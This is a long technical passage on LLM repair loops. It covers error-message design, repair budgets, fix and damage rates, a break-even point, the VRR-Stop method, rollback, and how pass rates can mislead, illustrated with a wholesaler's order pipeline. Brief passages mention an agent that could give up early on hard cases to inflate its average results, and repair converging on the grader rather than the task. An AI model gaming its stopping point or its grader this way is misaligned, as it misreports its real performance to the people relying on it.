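A more informative message can reduce the number of repair rounds needed. *SAGE-Loop* (Gu, Yu and Wen, 2026) tested this on 125 failures in a system that writes machine-learning code. With diagnostic feedback, the model recovered 74.4% of them within two attempts, compared with 64.0% with a generic repair prompt.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, separated the parts of the message. They built VeriHarness, a repair loop in which ordinary code controls the budget and decides whether to accept an output. Two small models played 50 TextWorld games, in which the player types commands to move between rooms and handle objects. Each model had to submit a plan of at most four commands and won only if the plan reached the goal. The loop allowed four model calls per game, equivalent to three repairs.

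In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The basic message reported only that this command was not admissible. A fuller message gave the command, its position in the plan and up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point. With the fuller message, the model replaced the invalid command and won.

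The table shows the games won out of 50 with each kind of message:

| Message after a rejection | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error only | 14 | 8 |
| Position and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, rejected command and admissible alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in JSON fields, with a failure label | 36 | 29 |

The list of alternatives accounted for most of the gain. The position and rejected command alone added four wins for Qwen and one for Llama, and the JSON format made almost no difference. Before any repair, win counts with the original error and with the full JSON message differed by only one game for each model, so nearly all of the final gap arose during repair.

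Ray and Goyal then varied the budget on 15 of the games. With the original error message, Qwen won four games and Llama won two, whether they had four, six or eight calls. With the full message, raising the budget from four calls to eight increased Qwen's wins from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer whose success rate stops rising after a few calls should improve the error messages before raising the budget.

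A message can also waste a round by hiding a second fault, as the code fences did in Verma's study.

The wholesaler's validator can list alternatives for some errors. If the model invents the lamp code DL-45, the error message can include the lamp codes in the catalogue. For the Leeds order, it can add that the delivery date must be 28 September or later. These details would make the record more likely to pass, but not necessarily more likely to be right. In TextWorld, choosing a listed command was not enough, because the plan still had to win the game. The order validator has no comparable test of whether the order is right, so its messages should also include an instruction to reread the email.

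### Longer budgets with other limits

A fixed budget of three suits order records, because a clerk can take over cheaply. A longer budget can make sense when each output is valuable and the validator can measure partial progress. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *ChipArc*, describe such a system for writing register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the circuitry of a chip. ChipArc allows 18 repair rounds per attempt on one benchmark, CVDP, and 16 on another, ChipBench. It combines the round limit with two others:

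- a stagnation limit with a window of 10, which ends an attempt that has stopped making progress;
- a cost limit per task, set at $11 on CVDP and $4.50 on ChipBench.

The stagnation limit depends on a graded measure of progress, which a validator that returns only pass or fail doesn't provide. ChipArc ranks each candidate by whether it compiles, whether it runs and what share of tests it passes, and keeps a new version only if it ranks higher than the best so far.

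When an attempt fails, ChipArc discards the history and starts again from new drafts. Wang and colleagues compared this restart with spending the same nominal budget on more rounds of the old attempt. In 18 matched cases where the first attempt had failed, the restart solved 12 and the longer attempt solved 5. A restart can produce a different design, while longer repair tends to refine the same flawed one. But on ChipBench with the Kimi K3 model, restarts took 28% of the model spending and produced 3 of the 115 passes, at about eleven times the average cost per pass. That expense may be worthwhile for a chip design, but not for a small task such as a lamp order.

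Repair can work at least as well as starting over. Arimbur gave four models five independent attempts at each HumanEval problem. The smallest model solved slightly more problems than it had with repair, but the other three solved no more than they had with repair and used many more tokens.

Simpler pipelines can also detect stagnation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests stopping when the last three outputs are identical or when the edits shrink towards nothing. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for repairing graphics-processor code, uses four such signals, including duplicate code, to end a five-round loop early. To catch oscillation between two versions, the loop has to compare each candidate with all earlier ones, because each candidate differs from the one just before it.

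*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes a repair agent for code that runs on AI accelerator chips, with separate limits for different faults. The agent gets five repair rounds and can use at most three on build errors, so build errors cannot take up every round. A program outside the agent counts the rounds and makes every stopping decision. An agent that could influence when it stops might give up early on hard cases and so improve its average results.

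### What to do with exhausted cases

The developer has to decide in advance what happens when the repair rounds run out. One option is to return an error and no output, which suits work that the pipeline can replace, but not the wholesaler's customer orders, which cannot be discarded. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and discards any question that still fails after three retries. The pipeline can always write another question, although discarding may remove hard questions more often than easy ones.

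A second option is to pass the case to a person. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system that does this when turning school curricula into maps of concepts and skills. The system resolved 67.6% of 241 chapter runs by itself and escalated the rest. After a redesign at run 77, it resolved 91.5% without escalation, but the redesign changed the checks, the models, the attempt budget and the retry loop together, so the effect of the budget can't be separated from the other changes. The reported cost of $1.19 per chapter excludes the reviewer's time, which a developer needs to include when comparing budgets. For each escalated chapter, the system saves every attempt with its prompt so the reviewer can see what it has already tried.

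The third option is to return the best version, clearly marked as failed. ChipArc does this, and an engineer may find a circuit that passes most of its tests a useful starting point. The ten-line loop returns the last candidate, which is not always the best, so a developer who wants the best one has to save every version and needs a way to rank them. The output also has to include the failure mark in a field that the next program checks, or that program may treat the output as accepted.

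The second and third options work together for the wholesaler's 50 orders that ran out of repair rounds. A clerk receives the email, the latest record and its remaining errors, and the warehouse system rejects the record until the clerk has corrected it.

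## When another repair round makes the output worse

A repair round can make the output worse, because the repairer may rewrite parts that were already right. Choosing a repair limit by counting newly accepted records ignores this harm and assumes that a late round will, at worst, waste money. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends partly on the repairer and partly on how many outputs were valid before the round.

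### The break-even point

If the repairer rewrites every candidate, the fix rate α (invalid to valid) and the damage rate β (valid to invalid) determine how validity changes. Let Q(t) be the share of candidates that are truly valid after round t. Of the valid share Q(t), a fraction 1 − β stays valid. Of the invalid share 1 − Q(t), a fraction α becomes valid. Adding the two gives the share that is valid after the next round:

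Q(t+1) = Q(t)(1 − β) + (1 − Q(t))α

A repairer with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1 fixes 40% of invalid candidates and breaks 10% of valid ones in each round. If half the candidates are valid at the start, validity rises to 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.65 after one round and to 0.725 after two. If 90% are valid at the start, the same repairer lowers validity to 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.85 after one round. With 1,000 order records, it would fix 40 of the 100 invalid ones and break 90 of the 900 valid ones.

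One round changes validity by (1 − Q)α − Qβ, which is zero when

Q = α / (α + β).

This is the break-even point, here 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Repairing every output raises validity if it is below that point and lowers it if it is above. With these rates, each round halves the distance to 0.8, so validity approaches 0.8 from both starting points. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same equation for repeated self-correction and calls the limit an upper bound on accuracy. The limit is an upper bound only for a system that starts below it, since one that starts above it gets worse.

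According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), repairing every output helps only if the fix rate is high enough relative to the damage rate, and the required ratio rises with the starting validity. At a starting validity of 75%, the fix rate has to be more than three times the damage rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times the damage rate, so a repairer that damages more than one in 19 valid outputs lowers overall validity even if it fixes every invalid one.

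### Measured fix and damage rates

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. The results on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) show how much the starting point matters.

| | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before revision | 89.3% | 17.4% |
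| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Break-even point | 87% | 65% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.1 | +25.5 |

The larger model made a far smaller share of its correct answers wrong, but it still lost accuracy because it had so many correct answers to start with. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 BoolQ settings and 10 of 28 GSM8K settings. These models had no error message, so a repairer given a specific one may do better.

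Repair can make answers worse even when the model has evidence to check them against. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three small open-weight models check their answers to financial questions against the supplied documents and revise them. The researchers scored each answer on separate requirements, such as the right figure for the right year. Generic checking recovered 8.1% of the missed requirements and damaged 6.7% of the satisfied ones. At those rates, revision increases the number of satisfied requirements only if the drafts satisfy fewer than about 55% of them.

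Guo and colleagues' own method first estimates how much of a draft is wrong and leaves the draft alone if the estimate is below break-even. Otherwise it points the model to the relevant passage and allows only an addition or a local replacement. Over all drafts, including those left alone, it recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. On the drafts it sent for repair, the rates were 20.3% and 5.3%. When they changed one part of the method at a time, pointing to the passage and limiting the edit contributed most of the gain.

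A repairer may fix only a modest share of the errors it knows about. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that when a command-line agent's own check correctly exposed an error, the agent repaired it in 49.36% of cases on average. Across the ten agents tested, the rate ranged from 23.65% to 75.68%.

These numbers depend on the prompt as well as the model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material written by a second model. A developer therefore has to measure α and β with the actual repair prompt, and again after changing it.

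The measurement also requires judging each output before and after repair, because total scores don't show how often repair fixes wrong outputs and how often it damages correct ones. Reitich cites a published GPT-4 result in which self-correction lowered the score from 191 to 183 out of 200. The model may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and damaged eight correct ones, or fixed all nine and damaged 17.

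### Repairing only what the validator rejects

The equation for Q(t+1) assumes that every candidate goes to the repairer. In a loop that stops on acceptance, only rejected candidates go there, so damage requires a false rejection and a fix requires a correct one. In one round, such a loop changes validity by

(1 − Q)(1 − ρ0)α − Qρ1β.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) derives the same condition in different notation. It also reports on a spreadsheet verifier that caught only about a fifth of faulty tasks but caused no observed damage through false alarms.

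The wholesaler can combine this formula with the error rates of its judge at each threshold. The table gives the expected result of one repair round on 1,000 records, of which 900 are valid, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1:

| Judge's threshold | Invalid records repaired | Valid records repaired | Fixed | Damaged | Valid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 23 | 20 | 2 | 918 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 90 | 32 | 9 | 923 |
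| 0.9 | 95 | 270 | 38 | 27 | 911 |
| None (repair everything) | 100 | 900 | 40 | 90 | 850 |

The validator helps by lowering the share of valid records that the repairer receives. At a threshold of 0.8, 90 of the 170 rejected records are valid, or 53%, well below the break-even point of 80%. At 0.9, the share is 74%, and the repair round improves the output only slightly. But a stricter threshold also lets fewer wrong records through, so the best threshold for repair may not be the best one for deciding what to ship.

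The table probably understates the danger of false rejections. It uses the same damage rate for all valid records, but a false complaint can prompt the repairer to change something correct, as with the late-written Leeds order. At a threshold of 0.8, the round stops being worthwhile once β after a false rejection exceeds about 0.36.

### What repair damage looks like

A damaged output often still looks plausible. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?*, collected concrete cases. They built 52 records of computer-network experiments, each with configurations, logs and written claims, and planted at least one inconsistency in every record. An agent had to correct the record and preserve the claims that the evidence supported. The repairs failed in five ways:

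- The agent corrected a false statement in one place and left it in another. In one record, an experiment removed some forwarding rules from a software switch, but the repaired record still listed them in the final state.
- The agent replaced one unsupported claim with another. The evidence showed how individual filters treated some test traffic, but not whether it reached its destination. The record claimed that the network blocked the traffic end to end, and the repair claimed that it did not.
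- The agent deleted valid content along with the error. A report generalised from one tested connection between routers to all such connections. The repair removed the generalisation, but also the correct statement of what the test had covered.
- The agent narrowed a claim to something plausible but cited a source location that did not exist.
- The agent explained the correction in readable prose and returned no record that a program could parse.

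The third kind is the clearest case of damage. In the order pipeline, the equivalent would be a repair that corrects the Leeds delivery date but also changes twelve lamps to ten.

Zhang and colleagues ran 23 combinations of model and agent software five times on every record. Of the 5,980 outputs, 65.3% met all the requirements. Among the 2,076 failures, 33.6% (about 12% of all outputs) failed a check that the agent had kept supported content. Only 3.9% of the failures kept the planted unsupported conclusion. The scoring is strict because an agent also had to report each fault correctly. Since the errors were planted, the results can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur in practice.

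The fix-and-damage model misses much of this harm. All 52 records were invalid at the start, so a repair that removed one error and added another left the record invalid and did not count towards β. A developer has to track individual fields or checks to see such damage.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined whether repairs break security checks in Terraform code, which describes cloud infrastructure. The study tracked 30 checks over up to five repair rounds with two models from 2024. In 24.8% of the rounds that could be compared, at least one check that had passed before the repair failed after it. But one check can apply to several storage buckets, and this figure includes cases where it passed for one bucket and failed for another. Counting only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere lowers the figure to 5.2%. This stricter count avoids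 ambiguous cases but misses real damage to a single bucket. In 79% of the cases in the broader count, the repair restructured the code, for example by adding or removing resources, which favours small edits.

### How acceptance can rise while validity falls

A developer normally sees the acceptance rate and not Q. The validator accepts valid candidates with probability 1 − ρ1 and invalid ones with probability ρ0, so the expected acceptance rate is Q(1 − ρ1) + (1 − Q)ρ0, or

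A = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)Q.

The factor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 measures how well the validator distinguishes valid from invalid candidates. It is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. With ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, the factor is 0.7, so if validity falls from 90% to 85%, acceptance falls from 83% to 79.5%.

If the factor is positive and both error rates stay the same, expected acceptance moves in the same direction as validity, so it can rise while validity falls only if the error rates change. Suppose repair makes wrong records more convincing, so that ρ0 rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while validity falls to 0.85. Acceptance then rises to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 85.5%. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* also lists a low factor as a possible cause. By itself, a low factor only makes acceptance a weak signal of validity, so chance variation can raise acceptance even when validity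 falls.

Another repair round can make the output worse because the repairer works from the validator's objections. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that this feedback can make a retry loop "converge on the grader rather than on the task".

The formula applies when the validator rechecks every current candidate in each round. A running total of outputs accepted so far is a different measure, because it cannot fall even when validity does.

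### VRR-Stop: weighing one more repair

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* turns the break-even rule into a stopping method called VRR-Stop (for "verify-repair-repeat"). The method needs estimates of all four rates before the run. It estimates α and β from at most 300 pairs of outputs, labelled before and after a repair. It estimates ρ0 and ρ1 without labels. The validator votes many times on each output, and a statistical model sorts the outputs into a high-acceptance group and a low-acceptance group. The method assumes that the high-acceptance group is the valid one.

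The loop then handles each output as follows:

1. It starts with a belief *b*, the probability that the candidate is valid. For a first generation, this is the share of first generations that were valid in the calibration data.
2. The validator votes M times on the candidate, and S of the votes accept it. The experiments used eight votes.
3. The loop updates the belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies *b* by (1 − ρ1)^S × ρ1^(M−S), the chance of a particular set of votes if the candidate is valid, and multiplies 1 − *b* by ρ0^S × (1 − ρ0)^(M−S), the chance if it is invalid. The new belief is the first product divided by the sum of the two.
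4. It calculates the expected gain from one more repair, (1 − *b*)α − *b*β.
5. If the gain is zero or negative, it returns the candidate. Otherwise the repairer writes a new version, the belief becomes *b*(1 − β) + (1 − *b*)α, and the loop goes back to the vote. After five repairs it returns whatever version it has.

Suppose the wholesaler uses three votes, a starting belief of 0.8 and the same rates as before (α = 0.4, β = 0.1, ρ0 = 0.2, ρ1 = 0.1). If only one vote is to accept a record, the belief drops to 0.22. The expected gain is 0.78 × 0.4 − 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.29, so the loop repairs the record. If two votes are to accept it, the belief rises to 0.91 and the expected gain is −0.055, so the loop stops even though one vote was a rejection.

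The calculation assumes that the votes are independent given the candidate's true validity. A judge that misses the wrong lamp in the York order will probably miss it every time, and repeated votes would then raise the estimated probability that the wrong record is valid. Repeating a schema check adds no information, because a deterministic check always returns the same verdict. For such validators, the developer has to estimate ρ0 and ρ1 from labelled examples.

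The paper also describes a fallback, VRR-Guard, for cases where labelled examples show that the validator can barely separate valid from invalid outputs. VRR-Guard doesn't use the four rates. It keeps the first version unless a later one gets at least five more acceptances than the first, out of eight votes. A first version with four or more acceptances therefore can't be replaced. The experiments tested the two methods separately and did not test automatic switching between them.

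### The GSM8K stress test

The paper's main test ran VRR-Stop on 500 GSM8K problems, with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, as generator, validator and repairer. The researchers changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of each problem, while the validator and the answer key used the original.

In one problem, a payment was due every 10 minutes. The model's first answer, $75, was correct but received only four of eight votes for acceptance. The repairer's copy of the problem gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which received six votes. VRR-Guard would have kept the correct answer because the new one led by only two votes.

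Without any repair, 70.0% of the final answers were correct. Five forced repairs with the mismatched prompt, made regardless of the votes, cut that to 11.6%. VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. The paper's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points is measured against forced repair, and making no repairs would have achieved 58.4 of those points. VRR-Stop's gain over no repair was 2.2 points, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8).

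A loop that stopped as soon as most votes accepted the answer, which is close to what many developers already use, scored 69.0%. That was only one point below no repair, even though the repairer was sabotaged. VRR-Stop scored 3.2 points higher than this loop, a small but statistically clear difference.

The next table compares this test with two others from the paper. The figures are shares of correct final answers.

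| Setting | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatched repair prompt | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal repair prompt | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B, mismatched repair prompt | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |

With the normal prompt, repair helped. The fix rate was 0.423 and the damage rate only 0.020, which puts the break-even point at 0.954. Forcing five repairs worked better than either stopping method because both methods skipped some useful repairs. VRR-Guard, the more cautious of the two, skipped more.

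Calibration failed in the Llama case. The validator accepted 39% of valid answers and 36% of invalid ones, so its votes carried almost no information. The statistical model could not separate the two groups and estimated the false rejection rate at 0.077, when it was really 0.609. Because that estimate was so low, the updating rule treated each rejection as strong evidence of an error. VRR-Stop therefore kept repairing correct answers, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 0.27 with 120 examples to 0.077 with 300. A few hundred labelled answers are worth paying for, because comparing the validator's acceptance rates on valid and invalid answers would have exposed the problem.

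The stress test also shows the limits of assuming fixed rates. In the first forced round, α was 0.320 and β was 0.786. If those rates had held, validity would have settled near the break-even point of 0.289, but after five rounds it was 0.116. The rates also changed in the favourable setting, where the fix rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth. A developer who relies on the model should estimate the rates separately for each round.

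### Rollback, keep-best and strict improvement

If a pipeline saves every version, it can limit damage without estimating any rates. The simplest way is rollback, which restores an earlier version when repair fails. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* uses one model to revise another model's prompt, allows three attempts after each kind of rejection, and then restores the last prompt known to work. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a loop that goes back one version when its measure of error severity rises by more than 0.1. If the answers alternate between two versions, it returns the one with the lower error score.

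Another option is to run all the rounds and return the best version, but a weak validator may pick the wrong one. In the Llama test, picking the version with the most votes scored 45 points lower than VRR-Guard, which required a clear margin. If the validator is nearly random and a correct first answer is followed by up to five damaged versions, one of those will often get more votes by chance.

The pipeline also has to deliver the same version that it counts in its pass rate. Agyekum and Santos point out that earlier studies of Terraform repair reported the best result up to each round, which cannot fall as rounds are added. In their own data, the pass rate of the current versions fell from 83.4% in round 4 to 82.6% in round 5. A team that reports the best version but ships the last one would hide that loss.

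A stricter rule keeps a repair only if it measurably improves the output. Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, arrived at this rule after a disappointing experiment with a browser extension they built, in which a small local model restyles web pages to make them easier to read and use. In 100 trials with five models and no check on the edits, 24 pages improved and 20 got worse. On sites that were already accessible, 14 pages improved and 14 got worse, while on sites with many faults, 10 improved and 6 got worse. That difference fits the break-even rule but is too small to be statistically clear.

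Their new loop counts the violations on a page, applies the model's edit and counts again. It keeps the edit only if the total has fallen and no new type of violation has appeared. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries again with the list of failing checks, up to three times. On 42 test pages, the loop rejected all 126 edits from a program written to produce harmful ones and accepted the correct fixes for all 30 pages with planted faults. Both sets of edits came from prepared scripts, so the test shows that the acceptance rule works but doesn't estimate how often a real model would produce an edit worth keeping.

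The rule can miss new faults even when they are of a type it counts. An edit that fixes two low-contrast labels but gives a third label low contrast passes, because the total falls and the type of fault is not new. The step-by-step comparison that Chaves and colleagues use in the Digibee builder catches such edits.

A strict-improvement rule can also reject a useful repair. Removing a markdown fence may let the record parse and reveal a length error, so the error count stays at one and the rule rejects the repair. The loop should therefore rank a record that parses above one that doesn't, and compare error counts only between records that reach the same layer of checks.

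No rule of this kind protects content that the checks don't cover. If a repair corrects the Leeds delivery date but wrongly changes the quantity from twelve to ten, the error count falls from one to zero and the loop accepts the record. The wholesaler can prevent this particular damage with a few lines of code that compare the two versions and reject changes to any field not named in the error message.

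## Why the test that stops repair is usually also the final test

After repair, the wholesaler wants to know how many of its 1,000 order records are valid. The quickest answer is the number the validator accepted, which the loop has already produced. Developers also have better reasons than convenience for using the stopping test as the final test. These reasons support keeping the same criteria throughout a run, but the pass rate still does not measure how many records are truly valid.

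### The case for using one test twice

The test that stops repair checks for what the next program needs. The warehouse system cannot load an order without all five fields, so the wholesaler has to check for them at the end as well as during repair. Otherwise, the final test could pass records that the warehouse system rejects.

A different final test can also be unfair, because it may apply a rule that the repairer had no way to learn. Suppose the test requires a postcode in the customer field, but neither the schema nor any error message mentions one. The failures would then reflect the developer's incomplete instructions. This objection applies only to new requirements. A clerk who compares each product with the email is applying a requirement that the generator had from the start, so it is fair to fail the York record.

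Applying the same criteria after each repair also stops a developer from quietly relaxing them for difficult cases. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this an explicit rule in *Embodied-BenchForge*: "Repair never relaxes a failed requirement." Their system uses LLM agents to build benchmarks for robots, drones and other machines that act in physical or simulated spaces. It checks each benchmark question against a list of mandatory requirements and then a series of quality gates. When a question fails, the system finds the earliest step that caused the fault, redoes that step and everything that depends on it, and repeats the checks on the new version.

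For example, the system rejected a question that asked which of two vehicles in an aerial photograph was farther from the camera. Hidden depth estimates gave an answer (29.73 metres for one and 30.92 for the other), but the detection confidence was about 0.23 for both vehicles and the system required 0.25. A slightly lower threshold would have let the question pass, but rejecting it was right because the image did not show the vehicles clearly enough for a person to answer.

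A second test also costs money. If a clerk needs two minutes to compare an order with its email, labelling 200 orders takes almost seven hours. And if the wholesaler finds a better automatic check, such as a judge that catches wrong products, it will probably want that check inside the loop, so that the repairer can correct the wrong lamps. At the end of the pipeline, the judge could only count them. Once the judge is in the loop, the same test again both stops repair and serves as the final test. This is probably a large part of why separate final tests are rare.

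Sometimes no good second test exists. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that writes rubrics (lists of grading criteria) for a model that judges spreadsheets. They argue that no single check can show whether a finished spreadsheet is right, because it can be partly right in many ways. Their benchmark, SpreadsheetBench v2, supplies a reference workbook for each task, but comparing cells with the reference can penalise good work. In one task, a model replaced a typed-in rate with a link to a cell containing the same value. The task had asked for this kind of correction, but the benchmark's checker counted it as an error. The references can also be wrong. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the repaired rubrics and found a faulty reference in 11 of the tasks.

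### Why accepted outputs always pass again

A deterministic validator always returns the same result for the same input. The repair loop accepts a record only if the validator has passed it. If the final test uses the same validator and the record hasn't changed since, the record must pass again. The pass rate among accepted records is therefore 100% by construction, even if every one of them contains an error that the validator doesn't detect.

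The pass rate over all requests can vary, but it measures how often the loop finished within its budget. The wholesaler's trial run gives these figures:

| Repair budget | Accepted records | Pass rate among accepted records | Pass rate over all 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 910 | 100% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 940 | 100% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 950 | 100% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 953 | 100% | 95.3% |

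The last column helps the wholesaler plan because it gives the number of orders a clerk will have to finish. It doesn't measure how many accepted records agree with their emails.

*Source code for evoproc_procedures.repairs* shows the same construction in a published Python library that repairs procedures stored as JSON. In outline, its repair function works like this:

```
repeat up to max_tries times:              # default 10
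    errors = validate(procedure)
    if there are no errors:
        return procedure
    reply = ask the model to fix the errors
    if reply is readable JSON:
        procedure = reply
raise an error
```

The function returns a procedure as soon as the validator finds no errors, so running the same validator again on the returned procedures would also find none. The documentation accurately describes the result only as a "structurally valid" procedure. The repair prompt contains the schema, the error list and the faulty procedure, but not the text or task the procedure was based on, so the model has no source to check the meaning of its changes against.

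The function raises an error and returns nothing when a case fails, so a script that counts only returned procedures leaves the failures out of the denominator and always reports a 100% success rate. The function also validates at the start of each pass, so it never checks the result of the last repair. If the tenth repair succeeds, the function still raises an error, and the success rate over all requests comes out slightly too low.

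### When a second run can still fail an output

Repeating the test is worthwhile if a later step may have changed the output. Suppose the wholesaler's export step rewrites the dates in the Leeds order with the day first, but the warehouse system reads the month first. The order date becomes 28/09/2026, which the warehouse system can't read as a valid date because there is no month 28. Checking the exported file against the warehouse's date format would catch this, even though the record passed before export.

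A repair to one output can also break another if they share code. This happened often in *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built simulated copies of 50 phone apps from 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in the real apps, so that AI agents could practise without touching real accounts. All the recorded tasks, or workflows, for one app run in the same simulation.

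The team made 1,884 repair edits to the simulations. After each edit they reran every workflow that depended on the changed part, and 233 edits (12.4%) broke a workflow that had previously passed. If they had reused the later steps of the earlier runs, they would have missed 214 of the 233. They put the execution overhead of the fresh runs at 1.9 times, which is worthwhile when edits break working workflows this often.

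A second run can also give a different result if the test is unstable, as a model judge often is. Suppose the wholesaler's judge, at its threshold of 0.8, scores 1,000 first drafts, of which 800 are valid. It accepts 720 of the valid records (90%) and 40 of the invalid ones (20%). If its errors are independent from run to run, a second run on these 760 records accepts 648 valid ones and 8 invalid ones, a pass rate of 86%. If the judge repeats the same errors every time, all 760 pass again, including the 40 invalid ones. The second pass rate therefore measures how consistent the judge is, but not whether its decisions are correct.

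Real judges fall in between. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a judge grade the same 242 spreadsheets three times with the same rubrics, and its pass or fail verdict changed for 9.1% of them. The figure was 16.5% before the team recalculated the files so that the judge could see computed values. Much of the instability thus came from the judge's input, which a developer can often fix more easily than the judge itself.

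### Pass rates compared with independent results

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment showing that a pass rate can be a poor measure of quality. Their main system replays each recorded workflow in the simulated app and compares the result with the original recording. For comparison, they built a self-validation version from the same recordings, with the same models and construction stages. Its tests came from the same interpretation of the app as its code, so a misunderstanding could appear in both. Each version allowed up to three waves of repair.

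| | Main system (checks against recordings) | Self-validation version |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows passing before repair | 1,171 of 1,570 (74.6%) | 1,294 of 1,570 (82.4%) |
| After wave 1 | 1,432 | 1,467 |
| After wave 2 | 1,535 | 1,539 |
| After wave 3 | 1,570 (100%) | 1,570 (100%) |
| Passing an independent review of 200 workflows | 91.1% | 79.1% |
| Training gain in simulation (percentage points) | 16.7 | 17.7 |
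| Training gain on real phones (percentage points) | 15.7 | 9.7 |

On its own tests, the self-validation version passed more workflows at the first attempt, needed fewer repairs and also finished at 100%. But it did worse than the other version in the independent review, where a separate model compared each run with the original recording without knowing which system had built the app. The model checked six things, including the screens, the effect of each action and the final result.

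The team trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately in the main system's simulated apps and in the self-validated ones, then tested both versions on 100 matched tasks in simulation and on real phones. The gains in simulation were almost equal. On real phones, the version trained in the main system's apps kept 94.0% of its gain, compared with 54.7% for the version trained in the self-validated apps.

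In a third system, which the team rebuilt from a published method, a simulated app could mislead an agent. In the real Meituan, a Chinese services app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen and leaves the setting unchanged. The simulated version turned the setting off immediately. It passed a check of the final value, so an agent that practised there would be rewarded for something that does not work in the real app.

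The independent review may favour the main system somewhat, because both rely on comparison with the recordings. Human annotators who relabelled the same runs found a similar gap, 12.8 points compared with the model's 12.0, but they used the recordings too. The phone test is stronger evidence because it uses the real apps. It covers only one small model and 100 tasks, but the 6.0-point difference was large compared with the standard deviation of 1.0 between training runs.

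All 200 workflows passed the self-validation tests during construction, but only 160 passed when the team applied those tests to new runs. The independent review still found faults in 22 of those 160 runs (13.8%), compared with one of the 176 new runs that passed the main system's check.

A rising pass rate can also accompany a real improvement. Jiang and colleagues report that 93.7% of their generated questions met all the mandatory requirements, compared with 62.4% when they removed checking and repair. The loop repairs questions to meet these same requirements, so a large rise is expected. But human annotators also scored samples of the questions for quality, and the average score was 91.3 with checking and repair and 68.0 without. These scores are much better evidence that the process helped. The comparison removes checking and repair together, so part of the improvement may come from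 discarding bad questions instead of repairing them.

A large drop in the valid rate did not always come with a large drop in the quality score. For the drone benchmark, the team left out one late step, a statistical analysis of how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. The valid rate fell from 93.7% to 81.1%, but the quality score fell only from 89.2 to 88.5. A developer who looked only at the valid rate would have overestimated how much that step contributed to quality.

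In RubricCraft, acceptance rose with repair, but independent measures barely changed. Its loop tests each rubric on attempts at the spreadsheet task and checks for unfair, missing or uncheckable criteria. The team set the acceptance threshold in advance. A rubric had to pass on most attempts, and any remaining defect had to change the grade by less than 0.8 points out of 4. The loop accepted 80% of 305 rubrics without repair, 96% after at most one repair and 99% after at most two.

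Hasanbeig and colleagues then tested whether repair had made the rubrics more lenient. Across 39 repairs of genuine defects, the rubric's score fell in 13 cases, rose in 12 and stayed the same in 14. The test is a little noisy, because each round graded a new attempt at the task, but it gives no sign that rubrics were accepted because they had become more lenient. The researchers point out that scores cannot show whether a rubric has become more accurate, because they change with how lenient or harsh the rubric is.

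The researchers measured accuracy with the benchmark's own cell checks. The unrepaired rubrics passed 32.7% of clearly wrong spreadsheets and the repaired ones passed 32.1%, so repair made almost no difference. The loop had changed only 30 of the 259 rubrics in the main comparison, so the average could not change much. But the changed rubrics did not improve on another measure either, covering 39.1% of the benchmark's required corrections before repair and 35.9% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

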